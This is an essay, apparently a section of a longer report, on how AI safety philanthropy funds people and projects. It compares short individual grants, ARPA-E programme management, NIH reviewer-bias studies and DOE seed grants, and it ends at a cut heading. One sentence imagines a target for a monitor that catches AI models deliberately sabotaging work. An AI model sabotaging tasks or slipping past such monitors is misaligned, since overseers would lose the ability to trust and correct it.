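Few funders publish the length of their grants to individuals, but the amounts give a rough idea. Asya Bergal, the Long-Term Future Fund's former chair, reports in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million between March 2022 and March 2023. The average grant, about $34,600, would last someone who needs $80,000 a year about five months. BlueDot's transition grants have averaged about $60,000, which would last nine months at the same rate. These averages are only a guide, because some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants went to organisations or paid for expenses other than salaries.

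Individual cases fit the same pattern. EA Funds' *December 2021* list includes a $44,552 grant that supplemented a three-month grant from Open Philanthropy, for a couple of promising people learning to work on alignment research infrastructure. A commenter on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* questioned the value of paying one person $100,000 for six months of AI safety work when the same sum could treat more than 50,000 patients in rural Uganda.

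When AI safety funders do offer several years of support, they may attach conditions that the Howard Hughes scheme avoided. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) let applicants ask for multi-year funding, but allowed the Institute to pay for longer or larger projects in instalments as they reached milestones. This protects the funder's money, but it also gives researchers a reason to choose milestones they are sure to reach. Azoulay and colleagues think the ordinary grant system encourages the same behaviour.

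Doctoral fellowships offer more security, because a doctorate takes years. But the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is not accepting applications for its PhD fellowship this autumn while it reassesses the programme.

A grant to a person can also end for reasons unrelated to the research. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, citing his public statements, which it considered contrary to its values. It had already paid him a smaller, faster grant.

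AI safety's grants to individuals seem to select people without giving them long-term security, at least where the terms are known. But not all recipients lack a track record. AI2050's fellows have one, and many career changers have one in another field, which may be some evidence of their ability but little evidence of their judgement on AI safety. Even the Long-Term Future Fund's list from December 2021 includes $30,000 of general support for a technical researcher whose work the grantmaker already admired. That grant shares two features of Howard Hughes funding, a proven recipient and freedom, but provides a small fraction of the money.

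This limits how far the Howard Hughes result supports such grants. If the investigators did better because they felt secure, a five-month grant doesn't provide that security. If they did better because the Institute chose well, a funder of newcomers can't choose in the same way, because the Institute's candidates had years of published work.

Another argument for short grants to newcomers is that they are a cheap way to find out who is good. A funder that pays 20 people for six months spends as much as one that pays two people for five years, but can assess ten times as many people. The Howard Hughes scheme would then be a model for the next stage, once a few of the 20 have done impressive work. AI safety has few grants for individuals at that stage. Its long, flexible grants tend to go to organisations. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot $25.6 million of general support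 over three years. A promising researcher who wants security therefore usually takes a job. This may work well for people who share an employer's research agenda, but someone with an unusual idea has to choose between pursuing it and having security.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports people who try to do good as effectively as possible. Bergal describes it as one of the first grantmakers to make small grants to individuals. It made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million. It was much smaller by the end. Its public database lists 20 grants worth $1.2 million for 2025, compared with $5 million to $6 million a year up to 2024.

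Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other funders had already set up large programmes for technical research, career changes and fieldbuilding. Parikh and the other managers had other work they thought more valuable. He had also come to doubt that the field most needed more hours of evaluation. He thought noticing good ideas that others overlook was more important, and that full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this because they spend too little time building organisations or doing technical work.

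The remaining reason directly concerns grants to individuals. Parikh writes that most of the fund's grants caused the Centre no problems, but that many of those he was most excited about were legally complex or risky for the Centre's reputation, including grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy. These took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider so that they suited the Centre's operations. He considers the Centre's caution reasonable and calls his own objection a matter of preference.

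The difficulty is partly built into person-based funding. A charity has to spend its money on charitable purposes, and this is easier to show for a defined project than for whatever a researcher decides to do next. EA Funds explained in 2021 that it had once thought a grant too general because it might cover work that a charity could not fund, but had since decided that it could make similar grants. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute has less of this problem because it employs its investigators and they work inside universities. A small fund that pays people working alone has no institution to share the oversight, so the freedom these grants offer makes them expensive to administer.

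### The Transformative AI Fund

About $3.7 million remained when the Long-Term Future Fund closed. Its managers kept control of roughly three-quarters, to spend on existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. They assigned the rest, about $0.9 million, to the Transformative AI Fund, its successor at EA Funds. Lightcone Commons agreed to waive its fees on the money. A commenter on Parikh's post welcomed this but pointed out a more serious conflict of interest, which is that many recipients in such a small field will be friends or former colleagues of the people who choose them. That problem is worse for person-based grants than for project grants, and worst when an applicant has no public record for outsiders to check.

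The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the fund will mainly support new projects by individuals and organisations, typically with less than $150,000. It can still fund individuals, and Parikh, who now advises it, understands that the Centre is working to reduce the legal friction. Its grants had not appeared in the public database by 1 November, but it plans to publish a first report before the end of the year.

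Parikh did not want the new team to inherit the old name, because he thinks the Long-Term Future Fund's record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, takes a similar view in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It will not rely on its evaluation of the old fund when it decides whether to recommend the new one. Donors to a discretionary fund are in much the same position as a funder of individuals, and they too need a new evaluation when the person making the decisions changes.

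The Transformative AI Fund describes its approach as "tolerant of failure", meaning that it expects most of its grants to achieve little and hopes that a few large successes will justify the rest. A funder can accept this and still refuse a second grant to everyone whose first project failed. By contrast, the Howard Hughes scheme let researchers keep their appointments after a failure and try something else. Only that kind of tolerance gives a researcher a reason to attempt a risky idea, and the new fund has not promised it.

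Five-year appointments would be hard to justify if AI may transform the field within two years. A funder could offer some of the same protection for less money, for instance by promising a one-year grantee three more months of pay if it doesn't renew the grant, and by letting grantees change projects without a new application. The freedom to change projects is especially useful when AI is advancing quickly, because a plan written in January may be out of date by June. Nobody has tested whether either measure would work without the rest of the Howard Hughes package, but both are cheap enough for a small fund to try.

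## Studies of programme managers with wide discretion

ARPA-style funding gives freedom to a programme manager, whereas letting grantees change projects without a new application gives it to researchers. The manager sets a technical goal, chooses teams to pursue it, oversees them closely and can stop their projects. The model is named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, which the US Department of Defense created in 1958. Admirers of the model usually cite the agency's early support for the internet and satellite navigation. The US government has since set up similar agencies for energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H).

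ARPA-E is the most useful of these for studying discretion. Its managers can overrule outside reviewers, but the agency still collects reviews of full proposals, so researchers can compare what the managers chose with what the reviewers would have chosen. DARPA doesn't use peer review, so researchers can't make the same comparison there.

### How the model works

ARPA-E hires technical experts as programme directors. Their three-year terms can be renewed, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), but nobody makes a career of the job. Gerbi (2023), in *Building a Culture of Risk Taking*, argues that this encourages sensible risks, because colleagues who aren't competing for promotion can criticise one another's plans frankly.

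The director then chooses a problem and sets a target. For BEEST, a programme that opened in 2010, the target was an electric-car battery that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, at a time when the typical cost was $800 to $1,200. Researchers usually submit short concept papers, and the agency encourages some of them to write full proposals. Outside experts score these, and applicants can reply to the criticisms. The director recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. The agency selected nine of 74 proposals for BEEST.

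The director and each team agree on milestones before work starts. They meet at least once a quarter to discuss progress. The director can rewrite the milestones, change the budget or schedule, or recommend that the agency stop the project.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) consider the model's central features to be a flexible organisation and directors with real authority to design programmes, select projects and manage them. They think the model suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies, where the usual routes from idea to use work badly. They consider a technology early-stage when it is at the bottom of an S-curve, where its performance has barely begun to improve and could still rise steeply.

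AI safety fits these conditions fairly well. It has a mission, its methods are young, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for some of the work. But it has no equivalent of BEEST's price per kilowatt-hour.

### Which proposals the directors chose

In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. The proposals had three reviews each on average, with scores from 1 to 5, and the agency selected 31 per cent of them. For each programme, they worked out which proposals the agency would have selected if it had simply taken the highest average scores. Of the 165 selected projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent would have been rejected under that rule.

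The directors did pay some attention to scores. If they had picked at random, about 69 per cent of the winners would have been proposals that would have lost under a strict ranking. An extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 percentage points if the agency had followed the ranking strictly.

The directors also seemed to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about. For example, they would be more likely to fund a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 than one with scores of 3, 3 and 3, although both average 3. When Goldstein and Kearney compared proposals with equal averages, an extra point of spread (measured by the standard deviation) raised the chance of selection by 14 percentage points. Proposals usually differed in spread by about half a point, so the typical effect was about 6 percentage points.

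That result is a little fragile, because it loses statistical significance when the analysis leaves out proposals with fewer than three reviews, where spread is hard to measure. A more robust pattern is that directors favoured proposals with at least one very high score and weren't put off by a low one.

But a high score from one enthusiastic reviewer may not be worth much by itself. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, found that selecting rejected conference papers that had one unusually keen reviewer did about as well as a lottery, judged by later citations. If ARPA-E's directors chose well, they probably relied on more than the scores. Several told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores and read the comments.

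Directors were also much more likely to fund a proposal that reviewers called "creative" in their comments, even after allowing for its average score. But Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, and this one appeared in only 2 per cent of reviews, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result.

A more ordinary explanation for some of the choices is that directors wanted variety. BEEST backed new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium, so that the programme would not fail if one approach did. An outside reviewer who reads only a few proposals can't judge what the whole set is missing. This is a good reason to give one person discretion, and it applies fairly strongly to AI safety, where nobody knows which approach will work.

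### What "no significant cost" means

Goldstein and Kearney compared the finished projects that reviewers had scored poorly with those they had scored well. Across all 165 projects, 45 per cent had produced a publication, 42 per cent a patent application, and 32 per cent some commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company. The low-scoring projects did about as well as the high-scoring ones on nearly every measure. But projects with at least one very critical review were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to have produced any of these outcomes, though the second difference is only weakly significant.

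It would be easy to read too much into this. With 165 projects spread over many programmes, the estimates are imprecise. For projects with low average scores, the best estimate is that they were 3 percentage points more likely to produce a patent application, but the data are compatible with anything from about 20 points less likely to 25 points more likely. Goldstein and Kearney write that the two groups "perform equally well on average", which is stronger than a result this imprecise can support. (Kearney also invests for a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, a connection the paper discloses.)

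The comparison also leaves out the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected, which matter most for judging discretion. ARPA-E did not fund them, so nobody knows what they would have produced. Every project in the data, whatever its score, had a director's approval. The result shows that a director who overrules reviewers doesn't obviously end up with poor projects, but we can't tell from these data whether the same money would have done more good under the reviewers' ranking.

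The results are also short-term. The oldest projects had started only six years before the study ended, and energy technologies take decades to spread. ARPA-E exists to find a few ideas that transform the energy system, but under a measure such as "at least one patent application", a trivial patent counts as much as a world-changing one. Goldstein and Kearney note that the averages might look the same if the directors' riskier choices led to both more failures and more huge successes.

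The study is also harder to apply to AI safety because its directors had about three written expert reviews, plus the applicant's reply, when they made each choice. AI safety grantmakers often talk to outside experts, but at Coefficient Giving a grant usually needs only one colleague's approval. So the study is evidence about discretion informed by written reviews, and a funder that skips the reviews can't cite it as support. Asking two or three outsiders for a page each on the larger grants would bring a funder closer to the conditions Goldstein and Kearney studied, and would leave a record for checking the grantmaker's choices later.

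### Changing and stopping projects

ARPA-E's directors used their power to stop projects fairly rarely, although it gets most of the attention in descriptions of the model. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the same National Academies assessment, counts 25 projects that ended early. It gives the number of completed projects as 440 in that passage and 234 elsewhere, so the share that ended early is either 6 or 11 per cent.

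Changes were far more common. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the true figure is probably higher because the agency's database did not record edits to existing milestones. When a team missed a target, the director tried to find out why, and might lower, postpone or drop the target if it had been too ambitious. If a team met its targets too easily, the director might make the later ones harder. On average, a project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its length by half a year.

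Each quarter the directors also rated every project green (on track), yellow (behind but able to recover) or red (the team had missed a major milestone and might not recover). About 7 per cent of ratings were red. A project that continued after a red rating had a 34 per cent chance of a better one the next quarter, so a rule of stopping at the first red would have ended many projects whose ratings were about to improve. Some of those ratings may overstate the recovery, since the directors could also relax the milestones.

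Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold ’em* that programme directors changed schedules more than budgets, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that a director had cut back were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut.

Goldstein and Kearney take this as a sign that active management reduces risk, since money saved on weak projects is available for others. That is plausible, but cuts can also cause poor results. A team that loses a third of its budget halfway through may lose staff and abandon experiments that a team with a small budget from the outset would never have begun. The finding is consistent with both explanations, and directors probably cut some projects that were already weak and weakened others by cutting them.

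The National Academies found no sign that changes of director hurt ARPA-E projects. Directors serve fixed terms that do not line up with the projects, which usually last two or three years, so 70 per cent of projects had at least one change of director. Those projects were, if anything, more likely to lead to a patent application.

### How AI safety funders start projects

The closest equivalent to an ARPA director in AI safety is a grantmaker who practises what the field calls active grantmaking. Hazell describes this as deciding what the field needs and making it happen, for instance by writing up an idea for a new organisation and pitching it to possible founders. Coefficient Giving paused an open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this work. Jake Mendel, who makes technical safety grants there, says he spends most of his time trying to bring in better proposals.

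While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, run one on practical policy skills. According to 80,000 Hours, the institute had already considered the idea, and Hazell's advice and grant persuaded it to go ahead. Coefficient also approved a larger grant of $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

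Kim (2026) points out in *What's wrong with grantmaking?* that an active grantmaker may persuade someone to apply, realise while reading the application that the person is wrong for the job, and then have the awkward task of turning them down. Active grantmaking also works only if the grantmaker happens to know the right people.

Project Tailwind is Coefficient's attempt to widen that circle. Alongside a public call for founders, Coefficient Giving is recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful referrals and holding pitch days. The funding comes in stages, which Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out:

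| Stage | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2m | Develop and test an idea, build a team | 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2m to $20m | Launch and grow an organisation | 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20m to over $200m | Start a very large organisation or expand a proven one | No standard period |

A founder whose idea is going well can apply for the next stage after as little as three months. Tailwind publishes a list of ideas, but founders can propose their own, and Coefficient expects the best founders to have strong opinions about what to do. In BEEST, by contrast, the director fixed the goal and teams competed over how to reach it.

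Kim, by contrast, would separate the project from the person. At present, one application has to show what the field needs, lay out a project and make the case for the applicant, and few people are good at all three. The Launch Sequence, run by the think tank Institute for Progress, invites ideas from people who may not want to carry them out. It pays $10,000 for a proposal it publishes and $1,000 for a bare idea. The institute then develops the idea into a plan, introduces it to philanthropic funders and helps find someone to lead it. Atlas Computing, led by Evan Miyazono, wants to employ people full-time to find and scope problems that nobody is responsible for, so that the right person can take them on.

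This division of labour makes the funder's decision easier, because judging whether someone can carry out a known plan is simpler than judging a stranger and a new idea together. The risk is that someone hired to run another person's plan may follow it long after it has stopped making sense, whereas a founder who has spent a year on the idea knows which parts can change. Tailwind is a bet that this difference matters a great deal, while the Launch Sequence is a bet that good ideas are going to waste for want of a founder. Neither has a record yet that would show which is right, and the field has enough money to try both.

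### How much of the model philanthropy has copied

A common criticism is that AI safety philanthropy has adopted the ARPA model's discretion without its discipline. The creators of new public ARPAs have a similar worry. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, ARPA-H's temporary first leader recalls the fear of ending up with "all the ARPA window dressing and none of the substance".

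| | Manager on a fixed term | Technical target | Hand-picked teams | Milestones | Changing or stopping work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | Three years, renewable | Yes, often with numbers | Yes, from an open call | Yes, with quarterly reviews | Changes common, stopping less so |
| Coefficient Giving, active grantmaking | – | Topics and project ideas | Yes | On some grants | Mainly at renewal |
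| Project Tailwind | – | Optional list of ideas | Yes | Progress needed for next stage | Mainly between stages |
| Launch Sequence | – | A plan for each project | Helps find a leader | – | – |
| Atlas Computing | – | A defined problem | Looks for someone to take it on | – | – |

A dash means the feature is absent or unclear. The table includes the last two entries because they do part of an ARPA director's job, though neither is mainly a funder.

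The criticism is right about fixed terms, since none of these organisations appears to limit how long a grantmaker stays. Some leave quickly anyway. Hazell spent two and a half years at Coefficient, which is shorter than one ARPA-E term. But Hazell moved to another AI safety funder, and someone who expects to stay in grantmaking still has to worry that an embarrassing failure will hurt their reputation. A three-year limit would remove some of that pressure, but it would also push experienced people out of a profession with perhaps 60 members, which seems a large loss.

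The criticism is weaker when applied to stopping projects. Most AI safety grants are short, so a project ends by default unless someone decides to renew it. A funder that makes one-year grants and refuses to renew a fifth of them stops more work than ARPA-E did. AI safety funders do seem to lack a routine for reviewing projects during the grant. Check-ins range from every other week to once a year, depending on the grantmaker, and 80,000 Hours has heard several stories of grantees who were shocked when their money ended, even though the grantmaker had tried to warn them. A red rating partway through the grant would be hard to misunderstand. Tailwind has a fast route for projects that go well, but its published terms describe no equivalent for projects that are going off track.

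Lack of staff is an obvious but only partly convincing excuse. ARPA-E directors said they could support roughly 20 projects at a time. At an average of $2.4 million per project over 2.7 years, that is about $18 million a year for each director, not far below the $23 million per grantmaker at Coefficient. The directors did have more help, including technical contractors and advisers on bringing products to market. Still, quarterly reviews of the ten largest grants in a portfolio would take only 40 meetings a year. For small grants to individuals, though, a review could cost more than it saves.

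### Targets in an unsettled field

Grantmakers have a serious objection to setting technical targets. BEEST's director could set a numerical target because everyone agreed that cheaper, lighter batteries would be useful and knew how to measure cost and weight. Coefficient tells would-be Tailwind founders that experts in AI safety disagree on fundamental assumptions, and that the outcome they are working towards, avoiding a catastrophe, is "nearly impossible to measure". A grantmaker who set a numerical target now might well choose the wrong one, and researchers would pursue it anyway if the funder were as dominant as Coefficient.

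The reply holds for the field as a whole but is less persuasive for particular problems within it. Nobody can say what number would show that AI is safe, but a grantmaker could ask for a monitoring system that catches a stated share of deliberate sabotage by an AI model, at a stated cost, on tests that the developers have not seen. People who disagree on most other questions might agree that such a system would be useful. Teams might tailor their systems to the test, so the director would need to change it often. ARPA-E's directors similarly revised their milestones as results came in.

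Public funders have already tried this approach. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which is modelled on DARPA, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety in particular settings. DARPA and the US National Science Foundation have a joint programme, AI Forge, that also follows the ARPA design. An advantage of a goal like Safeguarded AI's is that it is clear when a team has failed to reach it. But the goal also commits the whole programme to one view of how to make AI safe. Someone who thinks that mathematical guarantees will never cover the most dangerous systems would see little value in reaching it. DARPA usually protects against this risk by funding several teams to compete on the same problem, but that doesn't help if they are all working on the wrong problem.

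Kim suggests that funders first hire people to write an explicit strategy. She gathered from conversations with grantmakers at major funders that they have no written one for judging proposals. The strategy could set out, without numbers, which problems must be solved, in what order, and what would change the funder's mind. An outsider could then at least tell whether a grant served the strategy, which is hard when the strategy is in the grantmaker's head.

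Time is the other obstacle. An ARPA-E director spends the first 12 to 18 months managing inherited projects, designing a programme and finding teams, and the projects then run for nearly three years. A director who started in January 2027 would see final results around the end of 2030, well after many forecasters expect AI to transform research. A funder that wants targets has to set them within weeks, for projects that last months. Tailwind's pre-seed grants would be a good place to try this, because they are meant for testing ideas and the founders have to show progress anyway. Coefficient could ask each founder to write down at the start what result would make them give up.

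## Natural experiments on insider reviewers, replacement funding and targeted calls

In both the Howard Hughes comparison and the ARPA-E study, funders deliberately chose the winners, who might have done better than the losers even without the money. Economists can sometimes avoid this problem with a natural experiment, in which something other than merit decides who gets a grant or who reviews an application. One example is a funding cutoff that separates two nearly equal proposals. Economists don't have to persuade the funder to run a trial, but they can study only the comparisons that the funder's rules happen to create.

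### Reviewers who know the applicant's work

A reviewer who works on the same subject as an applicant can probably judge the proposal better than most, but may also want it funded because that would bring money and attention to their subject. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured both effects at the National Institutes of Health. The figures below come from an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), which linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that assessed them.

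Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Comparing cited and uncited applicants would be misleading, because good scientists are cited more. But each committee has 15 to 30 permanent reviewers, who stay for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. The two groups are similarly qualified, but the permanent members have more influence. Suppose one committee member has cited Smith and another has cited Jones, but only the one who cited Smith is permanent. Smith and Jones should be about equally good, but Smith has the more powerful insider. Li found that applicants in these two positions had virtually identical records.

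Li also had to work out how good the rejected applications were. The agency expects so much preliminary work that scientists often propose research they have nearly finished, and publish it even if they are not funded. Li therefore matched each application to papers the applicant published too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them, and counted those papers' citations.

One more permanent committee member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 per cent. Li attributes 0.5 points of this to bias, about as much as an applicant would gain if the proposal were a quarter of a standard deviation better. But committees also responded over 50 per cent more strongly to quality when a permanent member was close to the applicant, so an insider who recognised an applicant's weakness could lower that applicant's chance of funding.

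Overall, reviewers' expertise improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Li estimates that if committees had treated these applicants as strangers, the quality of the research they funded, measured by publications and citations, would have fallen by 2 to 3 per cent. In the published article, Li says only that the benefits "weakly dominate" the harms. Li also compared applications by the same scientist at different meetings and found that quality hardly predicted funding unless a reviewer was close to the applicant.

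### Insiders without a panel

Li measured the effect of one more insider on a committee of 25 to 50 people who average their scores. AI safety funders rarely use such committees. The Long-Term Future Fund gave each application to one manager, who scored it from −5 to +5. Colleagues could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, at one point 2.9. If the manager scored a friend two points too high and one colleague also scored, the average would rise by one point, compared with 0.05 on a committee of 40. At Coefficient Giving, where a typical grant needs one colleague's approval, the investigator's opinion probably has even more influence.

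A small group also makes fuller use of the insider's knowledge, so it is not automatically worse. But Li's reviewers were close to applicants only in that they had cited them, whereas AI safety grantmakers may be applicants' friends or former colleagues. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were its technical advisers and shared a house with its executive director. Grantmakers who live with someone learn whether that person is reliable, but learn less about whether their research plan is sound. They also have a much stronger reason to be generous than a reviewer who has cited the person's paper. Expertise only narrowly outweighed bias in Li's study, and with ties this close, bias could easily be the larger effect.

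Funders usually handle such ties by asking staff to disclose them and, if the ties are close, to take no part in the decision. AI safety has perhaps 60 grantmakers worldwide, so applying this rule strictly would often exclude whoever knows most about the applicant. Li said in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that it is hard to tell experts that "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest". A reasonable compromise is for the insider to write down what they know, including the tie, and for someone without a tie to decide. The funder could later check whether grants to its staff's friends turned out as well as the insiders predicted in their notes.

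Bias can also discourage people before they apply. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love reports Li's point that a scientist who expects reviewers to be biased against her field may put less effort into her research and her application. Li told the American Economic Association that a field which looks like an "old boys club" may put off students from minorities or rural institutions altogether. Li's figure of 2 to 3 per cent excludes this effect because it covers only people who applied. The effect may be larger in AI safety, where funders spend heavily on attracting newcomers and most of the money is not open to general applications.

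### Grantmakers' backgrounds

In mid-2025 the head of an AI policy group that was closing for lack of money used LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies to examine the backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The critic found six people with any experience of charities outside effective altruism, the movement in which much AI safety philanthropy began. None of the six seemed to have made grants there. The critic was not neutral, since all five funders had turned the group down, and the count predates this year's growth in funding. But the funders saw the critique before publication, and the critic reports that none of their corrections changed the main argument.

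The critic's explanation for the funders' choices resembles Li's finding about bias. The critic argued that the funders gave too much to research and too little to lobbying because their grantmaking teams had about four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate. But the critic also estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. The grantmakers' backgrounds were close to those of the people they funded, and these ratios can't show whether the grantmakers shaped the field or were drawn from it.

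One proposed remedy was a published scoring rubric, like those the critic had used for homelessness grants in the US. A rubric shows applicants what a funder wants and makes a grantmaker's preferences easier to notice. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has reviewers score every proposal on significance, innovation, approach, investigator and environment, so one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund was wrong to doubt that any well-run fund had such formal criteria. But Li found bias at the NIH, so a rubric is unlikely to remove it.

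The other proposal was to hire experienced grantmakers from ordinary foundations. Someone on the funders' side replied that few capable people want to make grants full-time, that assessing candidates takes a lot of staff time, and that fear of appearing self-interested keeps salaries down. The critic answered that foundation staff could examine budgets and performance targets while part-time advisers judged the technical work. Li's results support this arrangement over replacing insiders with outsiders, who would be less biased but worse at telling good research from bad.

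Outsiders may also rely on insiders without saying so. One Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluator told the policy group that because they weren't a Washington insider, they had mainly deferred to people who were. Those people presumably had friends and rivals among the applicants too, but a conflict-of-interest rule for evaluators would not have covered them. Funders should record whose advice they took as well as who made the decision.

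### What rejected applicants do next

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applicants for the National Institutes of Health's standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. They used the funding cutoff to compare winners with similar applicants who were rejected. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, a 7 per cent increase.

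Jacob and Lefgren think the effect was small because scientists who were turned down found money elsewhere. Li's account of the agency suggests two further reasons. Rejected applicants could resubmit the same proposal up to twice, so some won funding soon afterwards, and many had nearly finished the work they were proposing. The 7 per cent is therefore the effect of winning one round, when losing it was often a temporary setback. It also applies only to proposals near the cutoff, and the very best ones may have gained more.

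The agency's grants may have added more research than this result suggests. If a rejected biologist wins a foundation grant instead, the foundation has less to give to other projects. An agency grant can therefore make little difference to its recipient but a larger difference to the field, and comparing winners with losers can't measure the effect on the field.

The same reasoning applies to a donor in AI safety. Suppose a researcher asks the donor for $100,000 and, if rejected, would have a 70 per cent chance of getting the same amount elsewhere. On average, the donor's grant adds $30,000 to the researcher's funding and frees $70,000 of other funders' money. The donor loses little if those funders would spend the $70,000 well, but if they would spend it on projects the donor considers useless, the donor should count only the $30,000 as a benefit of the grant.

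When Open Philanthropy provided most of the field's money, applicants it rejected probably had a harder time finding other funding than those rejected by the National Institutes of Health. There are now more alternatives. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* pointed applicants to six programmes at four other organisations, three of them at Britain's AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation and Lightcone Commons have since started funding the field too. But more than half the money still comes from Coefficient Giving, and many funders choose their own grantees, so researchers can't simply apply to them. Funders who know one another may also share doubts about an applicant.

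The critic's policy group stopped work after five funders turned it down and no replacement money appeared. Open Philanthropy explained in its rejection that money for lobbying organisations was especially scarce, partly because donations to them get less favourable tax treatment. One closure can't show how common this is, and the funders may have been right that other groups were better. But it suggests that a grant for lobbying makes more difference than a grant for research that several funders like.

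Jobs at AI companies are a form of replacement funding that biologists rarely had on this scale. A rejected researcher who joins a company's safety team may do much the same work, with more computing power and better access to the company's models. In that case the grant would have made little difference, or even a negative one. If the researcher instead works on making AI more capable, the grant would have made a large difference. Companies are also unlikely to pay for some work, such as campaigning for laws they oppose or testing their products without permission. A philanthropist can expect a larger effect from funding that work than from funding research that a company would take over.

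Newcomers have fewer alternatives if they are rejected. In a companion study of postdoctoral fellowships, Jacob and Lefgren again found that winning led to about one extra paper over five years, but for these younger scientists that was an increase of about 20 per cent. Neither figure should be carried over to AI safety, but the pattern suggests that a useful question for funders is what each applicant will do without the grant. It is easy to ask applicants directly, although they have an incentive to say they will give up.

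### Small first grants and large second ones

Some applicants have few other funding options because nobody can yet tell whether their idea works. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied a US Department of Energy programme for small companies in this position. Winners of Phase 1 receive about $150,000 and can apply about nine months later for Phase 2 awards of $1 million. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and Howell compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, as the National Academies explain.

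In *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, a draft of the same research, Howell (2014) found that a Phase 1 award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. At $150,000 per award, each additional firm that attracted investors cost about $1.7 million. The awards also increased patents and revenue, and helped most for firms that were short of cash. Howell thinks the money helped because it paid for prototypes, and doubts that the awards worked as a seal of approval for investors.

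Phase 2 awards had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in citation-weighted patents. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this work for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes this to which firms applied. Almost 40 per cent of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and those that had attracted venture capital were especially likely not to apply. The rules excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors. Many of the most successful firms had therefore left before the second competition began, so the result mainly describes what $1 million does for those that remained, rather than whether small grants are better than large ones.

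The Phase 1 result is a good argument for AI safety seed grants that produce something a later funder can inspect, such as a working test for deception or a first training course. It is a weaker argument when nobody is ready to fund the next stage. Energy firms could take a prototype to many competing investors, while an AI safety organisation may have only two or three funders large enough to help it grow. A follow-on grant from one of them is also a less independent sign of quality than venture capital, because the funder may have paid for the first stage or know the people who did.

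The Phase 2 result transfers less well to AI safety. Private investors took over funding many of the best energy firms, but most AI safety organisations have no product to sell and will need philanthropic money at every stage. MATS could not have reached its present size on its first $250,000. If a funder avoided large grants because of Howell's study, organisations like MATS could not grow.

Howell's explanation is more useful than the result. Coefficient's Project Tailwind requires founders to make progress before they can move on to a larger grant. If its staff measured progress against the original plan, they would repeat the Department of Energy's mistake of penalising firms that changed course. They should also track founders who don't apply again. If the best ones found other donors or joined AI companies, the second-stage applicants would be a poor guide to how well the first stage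 had worked.

NBER also reports that grants to larger firms with many previous awards seemed to displace private investment, while the benefits came from small, young firms new to the programme. An AI safety funder could similarly expect its money to matter more to a new group than to an established one with several donors. But this concerns only whether the money changes what happens, and an established group may still do much better work with each dollar.

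### Paying scientists to change subject

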